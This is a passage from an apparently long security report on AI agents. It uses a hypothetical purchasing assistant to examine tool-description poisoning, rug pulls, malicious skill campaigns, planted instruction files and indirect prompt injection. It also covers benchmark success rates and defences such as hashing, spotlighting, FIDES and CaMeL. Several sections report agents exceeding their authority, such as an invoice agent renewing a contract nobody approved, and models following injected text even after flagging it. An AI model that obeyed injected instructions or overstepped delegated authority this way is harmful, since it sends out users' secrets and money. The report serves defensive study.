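Detecting stale descriptions requires observing the same servers repeatedly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compares 120 snapshots of the official registry taken over 88.6 days up to 28 July 2026. On average, 3.3 percent of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period changed their registry description within it. Over 89 days, 6.9 percent did.

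The text he followed is a summary of at most 100 characters that helps people find a server in the registry, not the tool descriptions that the model reads. All of a server's tool descriptions can change while this summary stays the same, and its code can change while both stay the same. Bharti says this explicitly, and notes that earlier research hasn't measured how often the live tools change. His figures show how the summaries change over time, so the company can't use them to estimate how often to expect changes from its accounting server.

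In his study, extrapolating from the daily rate of change would overstate how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, the registry entries of 1.47 percent of servers changed. If the changes fell on random servers, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36 percent, would have changed within 30 days. The measured share was 11.9 percent, because the same few servers changed repeatedly and three-quarters never changed during the study.

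Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and tested rechecking only the top 5 percent. This caught only about a fifth of the previously known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had any history to rank. About half of all description changes came from servers that were new since the ranking. He recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically rechecking everything.

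### Tool poisoning on current models

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025 by hiding instructions in tool descriptions. The instructions got the applications Claude Desktop and Cursor to send private data to an attacker. The company also described two variants. In a rug pull, the publisher changes a tool after the user has accepted it, and in tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool.

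*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed. The more capable models were often easier to exploit, plausibly because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test on 22–24 July 2026 and checked whether the attacks were carried out, not just whether the model would attempt them. In each run, an agent connected to an honest server, which could read files and make web requests, and to a malicious one with a poisoned tool. The user asked for something harmless. The researchers planted a secret in a file in the agent's workspace and ran the attacker's web address themselves, so they could see what arrived. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and a direct connection to a model API).

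Excluding errors and skipped combinations, the attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs (22.9 percent), with varying degrees of harm. In 255 runs the planted secret reached the attacker's address, and in another 487 the agent contacted the address without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371 the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, or read the planted file, but the researchers' server received nothing. Most of these 1,371 runs involved calls to tools on the malicious server itself. In the experiment that server only recorded the calls, but a real attacker could have used whatever they contained.

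The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 percent against GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent against Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, which counts against a general rule that capable models are easier to exploit. Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor, with the success rate rising from 21.6 percent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 percent for its successor. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

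A rate of 1.5 percent may still be too high for an assistant that pays invoices. The rate is an average over a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can look for one that works and keep using it. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, 93.5 percent of the combinations gave the same result, so a successful attack will often succeed again. The scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data. The results are weak evidence about attacks designed for a particular model, or about models released since July.

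None of the frameworks inspected the text of tool descriptions or compared it with an earlier version. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4 and 26.1 percent of the time. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 percent, because it does not allow two tools with the same name, and some of the attacks imitated the name of a legitimate tool. This rule can also block legitimate tools, many of which share names in the data that Wang and colleagues collected. AG2 had a rate of 4.6 percent because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker needed. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 on the basis of this low rate, since the model still proposed the malicious call and a different configuration might carry it out.

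### Who is supposed to check

The 2025 editions of the MCP specification instruct clients to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour, including its annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Of the 195 working servers in Afsar's sample, 192 used the June 2025 edition. The rule leaves each client to decide which servers to trust and for how long. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the specification calls security "implementation-defined" and sets no mandatory requirements for how software handles descriptions.

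They reported their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft said that an attack on its agent framework, AutoGen, would require the attacker to already control the MCP server, and that its documentation calls such servers trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, also expects users to vet the servers they connect, but promised to explain this better in its documentation. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said that protection against rug pulls comes from reviewing tool calls in the user's application, "not a notification the attacker controls."

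The maintainers are right that a malicious server would not announce its own changes, and a library can reasonably pass text along without editing it. But the answers from Microsoft and deepset depend on a decision to trust a server based on how it looked on one particular day. Reviewing each call has limits too. The framework Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it does not inspect the description that led the model to propose it. The employee would see a plausible payment and have no reason to ask what prompted it.

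### The skills.sh campaign

Attackers have exploited trust that a package had already earned. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills owned by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers published copies of existing skills under almost identical names. At first the copies did nothing malicious. After the copies had gained many installs, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys, and send them out with details of the machine.

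A model reads a skill as guidance on what to do, just as it reads a tool description. Zenity Labs, the security firm that found the campaign, describes it in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. A family of skills from the campaign appeared on the registry's trending list on 11 July 2026 and was still there when Zenity found it on 1 August. By then, its install counter had passed 1.7 million. Other attempts by the same attacker had lasted less than two hours before someone noticed.

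That number counts installs across the whole family, not victims, and one person or automated system can account for many of them. It also includes installs from when the skills were harmless. Someone who installed a clean copy would keep it until an update. The early installs were useful to the attackers mainly because a high install count and a place on the trending list persuaded later users that the skill was safe. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but this did not delete the copies on users' machines.

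Some skills are malicious from the start. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers discovered more than 230 harmful skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw between 27 January and 1 February. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and similar tools, and used convincing documentation to trick people into downloading malware. Inspecting such a skill before installing it could have exposed the problem. But the skills.sh copies would have passed an inspection in their early weeks, and a user who later relied on that result would have been worse off than if they had never inspected them.

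### Pinning a description

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes this weakness in tool descriptions partly to the protocol, which has no built-in way to tie a description to a fixed version or hash. A company can add this check itself. When it approves the accounting server, its framework computes a hash of each tool's name, description, parameter schema and annotations, and stores it. The framework recomputes the hashes at the start of every session, before the model reads anything. If a hash differs or a new tool has appeared, the framework withholds that tool until a person has compared the old text with the new.

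The hash must cover the parameter schema as well as the main text, because the schema has its own descriptions and an attacker can put instructions there just as easily. The two hashes being compared must also come from text in exactly the same format. When Bharti checked the stored verdicts of his own scanner, the scanner had removed surrounding spaces before computing a hash and his check had not, which produced 34 false alarms among 781.

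Pinning can only detect a change in the text, and the text can change independently of what the tool does.

| | The tool behaves as before | The tool behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| The description is unchanged | The hash matches. The tool is as safe, or as malicious, as it was when the company approved it. | The hash matches, so there is no warning. For example, the server now sends payments that it used to draft. |
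| The description has changed | The hash differs. The operator may have corrected a typing error or added an instruction that misuses another tool. | The hash differs. A person has to decide whether this is an honest update or an attack. |

Pinning works well against a rug pull that changes a tool's description. It can block the new instruction before the model reads it, even if the tool's code hasn't changed. It also blocks harmless edits, which someone then has to review. The amount of review depends on how often live descriptions change, which none of the earlier work in Bharti's survey had measured. If edits are blocked often and are nearly always harmless, the reviewer may start to approve them without reading them.

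A matching hash is no help if the company approved a tool that was already malicious, like the servers in OX's study that were malicious from their first version. Tools therefore have to be inspected before approval, and automatic scanning can do part of this. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instructions, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions, mostly because these contained instructions to use a related tool instead. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language or read like company policy. A human reviewer should therefore have every description translated and question any instruction to the model that falls outside the tool's own task.

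Pinning a tool's description also doesn't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stays the same. If the tool runs on the company's own machines, the company can pin the package as well, but this works only if the package contains all the code it runs. A skill or server that downloads more code while running can change its behaviour without altering the files the company checked. Zenity observed a server delivering such code in the skills.sh campaign.

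For a hosted tool, the company has no package to pin. In Afsar's census, 49.7 percent of the servers in the registry were available only as hosted services, up from 42.6 percent in July. The purchasing department can still test the accounting server. Each week, it could ask the server to draft a one-cent payment to the company's second account and check that no money moves until someone approves it. This would expose an operator who had changed the function but forgotten to update its description. However, a dishonest operator could recognise the test payment and hold it for approval while sending real payments immediately.

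## Retrieved content that may carry instructions

A company can approve a tool's description once and block the tool whenever the text changes. This doesn't work for email, because every message is new and the purchasing assistant has to read messages that nobody has checked. The threat model therefore needs a rule for text that arrives while the agent works.

### What "untrusted" means

Retrieved content is untrusted if the deployment does not allow it to authorise an action, even if the content is true and useful. For example, the assistant needs the amount on the paper vendor's invoice to do its job, but the invoice is untrusted even when the vendor is honest and the amount is correct. OpenAI has a similar rule that untrusted context must not authorise a consequential action on its own.

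People often treat three separate questions about a text as one: who wrote it, whether it is accurate, and whether it may direct the agent.

| Content | Who wrote it | Is it accurate? | May it direct the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | The paper vendor | Yes | No. The employee's request authorises the payment |
| Instruction file in a code repository | The project's developers | Usually | Yes, for ordinary work on that project |
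| Forwarded email | A colleague wrote the first line and a vendor wrote the rest | Unknown | The colleague's line may, if the company lets colleagues instruct this assistant. The vendor's text may not |
| Outdated setup guide | The genuine software maker | No longer | Only within limits that the company sets, such as a list of approved packages |

Invoices are a hard case because they are legitimate requests for payment. An agent can take a value from an invoice, such as the amount, without treating the invoice as a decision to pay. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

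Developers write repository instruction files for coding agents to follow, so a rule against all instructions in files would make those agents less useful. A developer who accepts such a file gives it limited authority. An agent can reasonably follow its instructions for running the project's tests, but not instructions to switch off the tests or send the developer's passwords somewhere.

A framework that judges trust by the sender's address would treat the vendor's text in the forwarded email as the colleague's, even though she may only have meant "please look at this". Her address also doesn't show that she is allowed to order payments, or that nobody has broken into her account.

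Knowing who wrote a setup guide is not enough to make it safe for an agent to follow. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes a test by the security firm Pandex. Pandex examined 8,565 llms.txt files, in which software makers publish guidance for agents, and found 237 references to packages or web addresses that were wrong or out of date, some of which anyone could register. It published its own test packages under such names, and an agent ran one within four minutes. Two OpenAI models ran the packages at least 90 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 30 percent of the time at medium effort. The agents were following genuine documentation with no injected instructions, so a filter for malicious text would have found nothing.

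### The instruction file in the downloads folder

Coding agents treat some files as authoritative because of their name and location. OpenAI's agent Codex, for example, looks for a plain text file called AGENTS.md in the folder where it starts. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes such a file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a coding agent that followed it tried to install a known malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

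Forever says a website can save a file to the downloads folder without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this step with a harmless file. So a website could have planted the customer's file, although this doesn't prove that one did.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90 percent of Forever's attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package. Codex follows the planted file only in a folder it trusts, but the downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The attack also changed settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command ran again in later sessions on other projects. Anthropic's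 Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers had to write a different file, which got it to hand over the user's login token in about half of their attempts.

Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures. Forever's customers probably use agents more than other companies do, so the share elsewhere may be lower.

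Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. This excuses the developers too easily. A framework could ask the user before it obeys an instruction file in a folder that websites can write to. The name AGENTS.md marks a file as instructions without showing that anyone with authority over the agent put it there.

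OpenAI had earlier considered a related attack in which NVIDIA testers used an instruction file to make a coding agent add a hidden delay to a program. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of a compromised dependency (a malicious package that the project already uses). That comparison makes sense when the attacker already has code in the project, but in Forever's scenario the attacker has none and only needs the user, or an agent with a browser, to visit a website. NVIDIA recommends protecting instruction files with endpoint security tools and watching them for unexpected changes.

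### Why models follow text they should only read

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They showed that an attacker without access to a chat window could leave instructions on a web page and wait for an application to retrieve them. Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.

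Ordinary software can reliably keep instructions separate from data. For example, a program looking up a vendor in a database can send the command first and the vendor's name separately. The database parses the command before it receives the name, so it treats even a vendor called "delete all records" as a name.

A language model receives its instructions and a retrieved email in one context, with markers to show where each part begins. The model learns in training to give the parts different weight, but nothing in its computation prevents words in the email from affecting its next action. An attacker can also imitate the style of a part that the model gives more weight, for instance by presenting text as a system notice.

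The model can't ignore every instruction it finds in retrieved text. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the steps in the README, the project's introductory file. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which attackers added a harmful step to such files, and agents sent out sensitive data in up to 85 percent of cases. The harmful step had the same form as the useful ones, so the agent had to judge whether the user would want it.

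### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide it. In one scenario, a marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

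Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, as the purchasing assistant does, were more vulnerable on average than coding agents, at 4.82 percent compared with 2.51 percent.

Participants saw the agent's reply, rewrote the attack and tried again, and successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that worked against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and reuse it on others.

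Developers and security firms often report test results as the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model), and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes a comparison that includes other developers' models.

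| Model and test | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
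| Muse Spark, same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

An attack success rate means little unless the test and the number of attempts are also given. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5 percent in the competition and 63 percent in the Gray Swan test with 100 attempts. The competition counted every attempt, including poor ones by beginners, while Gray Swan used strong attacks and counted the defence as failed if any attempt succeeded.

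Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7 percent chance per attempt against Opus 4.5, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The measured figure was 63 percent, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts in those mostly fail. The average is therefore a poor guide for any one company, because its deployment may be one of the easier ones to attack.

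Unlike a participant in the competition, someone who emails the purchasing assistant can't see its context or tool calls, and each failed attempt leaves an email that somebody might read. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the attacker can practise on his own copy of the same model and write to many companies at once. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, 500 malicious emails would produce one success on average.

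The lowest published rate needs similar caution. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Real attackers would also look for situations that the sample missed.

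### Training the model to resist

A developer can train a model to resist injected instructions by putting them into training examples and rewarding the model for continuing with the user's task. This seems to work, since Anthropic's newer models generally resist injection better than its older ones. In one evaluation without safeguards from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the attack success rate was 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 3.70 percent for Opus 5, both with extended thinking.

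Claude Sonnet 5 did best in that evaluation, at 0.93 percent. On the benchmark in the table, however, it was less robust than Opus 5, at 5.9 percent within 15 attempts. Resistance learned against one kind of attack may not carry over fully to another. General ability doesn't guarantee resistance either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between a model's score on a science test and the attack success rate (r = −0.31, not statistically significant). The differences between model families were larger.

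Training adds no extra step to the purchasing assistant's work, but an assistant trained to ignore requests in emails may also ignore a legitimate correction from the vendor. Attack success rates don't measure this failure, so a company should also test a model on legitimate messages.

### Filtering what the model reads

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for injected instructions and blocks or flags them. Some filters instead examine the agent model's internal activity while it reads. Developers can improve filters without changing the model, and the gains can be large. In tests of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0 percent without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the older safeguards and 1.4 percent with the improved ones.

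Safeguards can help much less in other settings. VentureBeat reports that for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they reduced the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent.

The filter reduces the agent's usefulness mainly through false alarms. Every legitimate invoice contains a request to pay, often with a deadline and a threat of late fees. If the filter blocks messages with urgent demands, it will block ordinary business, but if it allows them, it will also let through a forged invoice with no unusual wording.

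### Labelling the source

The framework can also mark which text came from outside. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two Microsoft methods that use source information differently.

The first, spotlighting, makes outside text look different to the model. For example, the framework may put a special character between all the words of an email and tell the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Spotlighting is easy to add, but it works only if the model obeys that rule. Hines and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that it reduced attack success from over 50 percent to below 2 percent with little effect on the model's work. They tested models that are now old, using attacks that were not designed to defeat the markings. Dziemian and colleagues cite later research in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences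 with reported attack success rates of zero.

With the second method, FIDES, ordinary software enforces the labels. Each piece of data keeps its label as it moves through the agent, and the software blocks a tool call if the labels of the data it depends on violate a policy. An attacker can't bypass this check with persuasive text. However, if a model reads an outside email and writes a summary, the whole summary has to inherit the outside label, even its harmless parts. Over a long task, more and more of the context becomes untrusted, and the agent can do less with it.

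### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

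On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The guarantees apply only to what the security policies cover, and someone has to write those policies. CaMeL also works less well when the steps of a task depend on the contents of the retrieved text. For example, a model can't plan the steps for "Do whatever the vendor's email asks" without reading the email.

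*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) generalises the idea: once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six patterns and applies them to case studies but doesn't measure success rates, so the drawbacks below are for the purchasing assistant.

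| Pattern | Mechanism | Cost for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can start a standard payment run but can't interpret an invoice |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of steps before it reads outside text | It can't add a step when an invoice turns out to be unusual. Outside text can still change values within a step |
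| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a limited answer, and another step combines the answers | It can't easily notice links between documents |
| Dual model | One model plans with placeholders, and another reads the text behind them | The planner can't reason about what an email says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Somebody has to write and maintain the policies |
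| Context minimisation | The framework removes text from the context once the agent no longer needs it | Later answers lose detail |

### One payment under CaMeL

Suppose the company rebuilds the purchasing assistant on the CaMeL design. An attacker has sent a forged invoice for 1,840 euros in the paper vendor's name. The invoice lists the attacker's bank account and contains a hidden instruction to send all future payments there.

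1. The employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the paper vendor. The planning model sees her request and the tool descriptions, but no emails.
2. The planning model writes a program: find the latest invoice, extract its number and amount, get the vendor's bank account from the company's own records, compare the amount with the purchase order, and pay.
3. The interpreter searches the mailbox and stores the email with the label "outside".
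4. The reading model receives the email and fills in a form with two fields, invoice number and amount. The form has no field for a bank account or for new instructions, and the reading model can't call a tool.
5. The interpreter checks the company's policy for payments. The account must come from the vendor records, and the amount must match an open order. If either condition fails, the payment goes to a person.
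6. If both conditions hold, the interpreter pays the real vendor's account.

The attacker can't redirect the money, however persuasive his text is. He can still make the reading model return a wrong amount, so comparing the amount with the purchase order matters as much as separating the two models. If the company is expecting an invoice from the vendor for 1,840 euros, the assistant might pay the right vendor on the basis of a forged email, and the company would have to sort out a duplicate later.

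A poisoned tool description would bypass the design's separation, because the planning model reads those descriptions. The assistant must also be unable to edit the vendor records, or an attacker could use it to change the account there first.

Legitimate exceptions take longer to handle. If the vendor changes banks, the assistant can't act on the email that announces it, so an employee has to call the vendor and update the record. This delay is worth it for payments, because a fake notice of a new bank account is the most useful message a fraudster could send.

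### How one email can affect a later session

Many agents save notes for later tasks. Suppose an email in March says that the paper vendor has agreed with finance to skip order checks. The assistant answers a harmless question about the email and saves the summary "Paper vendor: no order check needed." In April, the employee asks it to pay an invoice. The framework loads the note with the other saved preferences, and the assistant skips the check. The invoice contains no hidden instructions, so a filter that inspects it finds nothing.

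The summary makes the attack more effective because it omits the claim's source. Text that was part of a stranger's email in March looks in April like something the assistant or the employee had established. Even under CaMeL, such a note could reach the planning model if the framework treats memory as trusted.

Researchers have shown that attackers can plant such entries. Chu cites MINJA (2025), an attack that used ordinary queries to place malicious records in agents' memory in 98.2 percent of attempts. That figure measures whether the record was stored, which is easier than using it to cause harm later. The attacker also used the agent directly, whereas a vendor can only email the purchasing assistant. Other work in the survey found that planted entries can redirect what an agent does in later tasks.

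Chu's survey, which covers papers up to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions. Most of the success rates above therefore measure how well an agent resists an attack while it reads the malicious text, not whether it saved something that will affect a later session.

The simplest protection is to keep the source label when content is saved to memory. A note that came from an outside email is then still labeled as outside content in every later session, and the interpreter can block it from changing a payment check. The company can also make notes expire, have a person approve any note that relaxes a rule, and store each note with a reference to the message it came from. If an email later turns out to be malicious, the company can use that reference to find and delete every note based on it.

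### Can developers solve injection in the model?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Seven months later, Anthropic reported the Opus 5 results. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" with layered defences.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Cherny's claim is about a layered system that combines the model's own resistance, probes that detect injections, and Claude Code's Auto Mode, not about the model alone. OpenAI's claim is about whether the problem can disappear completely. A system can have a near-zero attack success rate on known tests and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found yet.

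There is still disagreement about where developers should put their effort. Models have improved quickly, with Opus 5 cutting its predecessor's rate on the benchmark by more than half. Better models also help where a fixed plan can't, such as when an agent is supposed to follow the steps in a README. Agents doing open-ended work will need to judge which instructions in a text serve the user, and containment can't supply that judgement.

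The case for containment is that this judgement can fail. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared weakness in how models learn to follow instructions, and call for system-level defences. A customer also can't verify in advance that a model will resist such attacks, but it can check that a payment function accepts only accounts from the vendor records.

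On present evidence, a company should rely on the model more when it can undo the result. If the assistant misreads an email and drafts a poor reply, an employee can correct it before sending. Attacks succeed less often against the newest models, and that may be enough protection for this task. A bank transfer is much harder to reverse, so the company should assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and use ordinary software to restrict which accounts can receive money.

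## What authority an agent holds and what its users believe they gave it

The purchasing assistant can pay a genuine vendor for something nobody decided to buy, even if software restricts it to approved accounts. When OpenAI's invoice agent tries to renew the document-signing subscription, every component permits the payment, but nobody has authorised the contract.

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle the renewal of a signing service. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone senior. A conventional program would stop, because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may reason that it needs the service to process invoices and conclude that renewing it is part of the job. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people who give an agent a loosely worded task also give it considerable authority over how to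 do the task.

### Four meanings of "allowed"

Someone who says that the assistant is allowed to do something could mean any of these:

- the software can technically do it;
- the assistant's credentials permit it;
- the task authorises it;
- the employee thinks she authorised it.

The answers often differ for the same action.

| Action | Can the software do it? | Do its credentials permit it? | Does the task authorise it? | Does the employee think she authorised it? |
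|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,840 euros for an open paper order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renew the signing subscription for 380 euros | Yes | Yes | No | She has never thought about it |
| Change a vendor's bank account | Yes | Yes, through her login | No | No, and she doesn't know it is possible |
| Use a colleague's password found in an email | Yes | No, the company never issued it to the assistant | No | No |
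| Dispute an invoice on a vendor's website | No, it has no browser | Yes, her account works there | Yes | Yes |

Dutta and Moharir's assumption about users mainly concerns actions like changing the bank account, where the assistant's credentials permit more than the employee realises. The opposite mistake can also be costly, because if she believes the assistant disputes wrong invoices and it can't, nobody disputes them.

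The employee also can't delegate authority that she doesn't have. If only the head of purchasing may sign contracts, the employee's approval would not authorise the renewal, even if she read the request carefully and agreed with it.

### How far the assistant can reach

OpenAI uses three terms to compare the risks of different deployments. An agent's *reachable surface* is everything it can read or do and every place it can send data. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible after security controls take effect. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can cause before someone or something independent has to make a decision.

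The purchasing assistant can reach the mailbox, the contracts, the vendor records, the payment function and any email address it can write to. Each payment can be up to 5,000 euros, and the most it can pay out is the total of all the payments it can make before anyone checks the account.

An approval gate reduces the maximum effect an agent can complete only if the approver doesn't have to rely on what the agent says. Approval before sending also can't undo what the agent has already read. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person approves every reply, the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

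### Permissions that are reasonable separately

The company has good reasons for each of the assistant's main permissions. The assistant reads contracts to check prices, sends emails to answer vendors' questions, and pays invoices. Together, these permissions allow actions that nobody considered when granting them.

| Permissions | What the assistant could do | Why the separate checks pass |
|---|---|---|
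| Read contracts and send email | While asking the paper vendor for a better price, it quotes a rival's confidential price | It may read the rival's contract and may write to the vendor |
| Send email and pay invoices | It accepts a one-year plan by email and pays the first monthly bill of 400 euros, which may commit the company to 4,800 euros | The bill is below the limit, and nothing checks emails for promises |
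| Read contracts and pay invoices | It finds a discount for paying early and pays 4,500 euros for goods that have not arrived | The vendor is genuine and the amount is below the limit |

Either an injected instruction or an honest attempt to save the company money could trigger any of these actions. OpenAI therefore recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as individually.

Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is more than most companies will test by hand. A company can more easily sort the tools by effect, such as reading confidential data, reading outside text, sending data out and spending money. These four effects form only six pairs, and the company can decide for each pair whether one agent should have both.

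### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates source code, ran on a shared computer. It had permission to write to the system directory that held the billing records, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. When one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

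The compiler had permission to change the billing file and the user did not, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler's owner had granted that permission for one purpose, and the user caused the compiler to use it for another by supplying the file's name. Hardy's remedy was a *capability*, a token that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

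The purchasing assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler when it can use the company's credentials to pay a bank account number taken from a stranger's invoice. The stranger doesn't need to write any instructions, because putting an account number in the expected place is enough. An agent is also harder to protect than the compiler, since the model chooses at every step which of the agent's permissions to use.

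### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the company adds a second agent that reviews contracts and can open all of them, including employment contracts. The purchasing assistant can't open employment contracts, but it can request a summary of one from the reviewer. If the reviewer accepts any request from another company agent, the assistant can get salary information through it.

The identity-standards organisation OpenID Foundation discusses such cases in OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Agents can accumulate more privileges than any one party should have, and the service at the end of a chain may see only the last agent and not the person who started it. The submission recommends reducing authority at each step. If A₀ is what the employee may do, A₁ is what she gives the assistant and A₂ is what the assistant gives the reviewer, then:

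A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

Each agent gets at most the authority of the party before it. The reviewer would open the contract with a token derived from the employee's request instead of its own broad login, so it couldn't open the employment contracts. This part of the submission reports its members' experience rather than measurements, so it doesn't show how often delegation between agents goes wrong.

The source of an instruction can also become unclear when an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, called a subagent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the subagent receives its task where it would normally find the user's request, so the task looks authorised even if the main agent invented it. Anthropic runs a check before the handover, while the task can still be compared with what the user asked for. It runs another when the subagent returns its results, in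 case malicious text misled the subagent while it was working, but this second check only adds a warning to the results.

### Exceeding authority without an attacker

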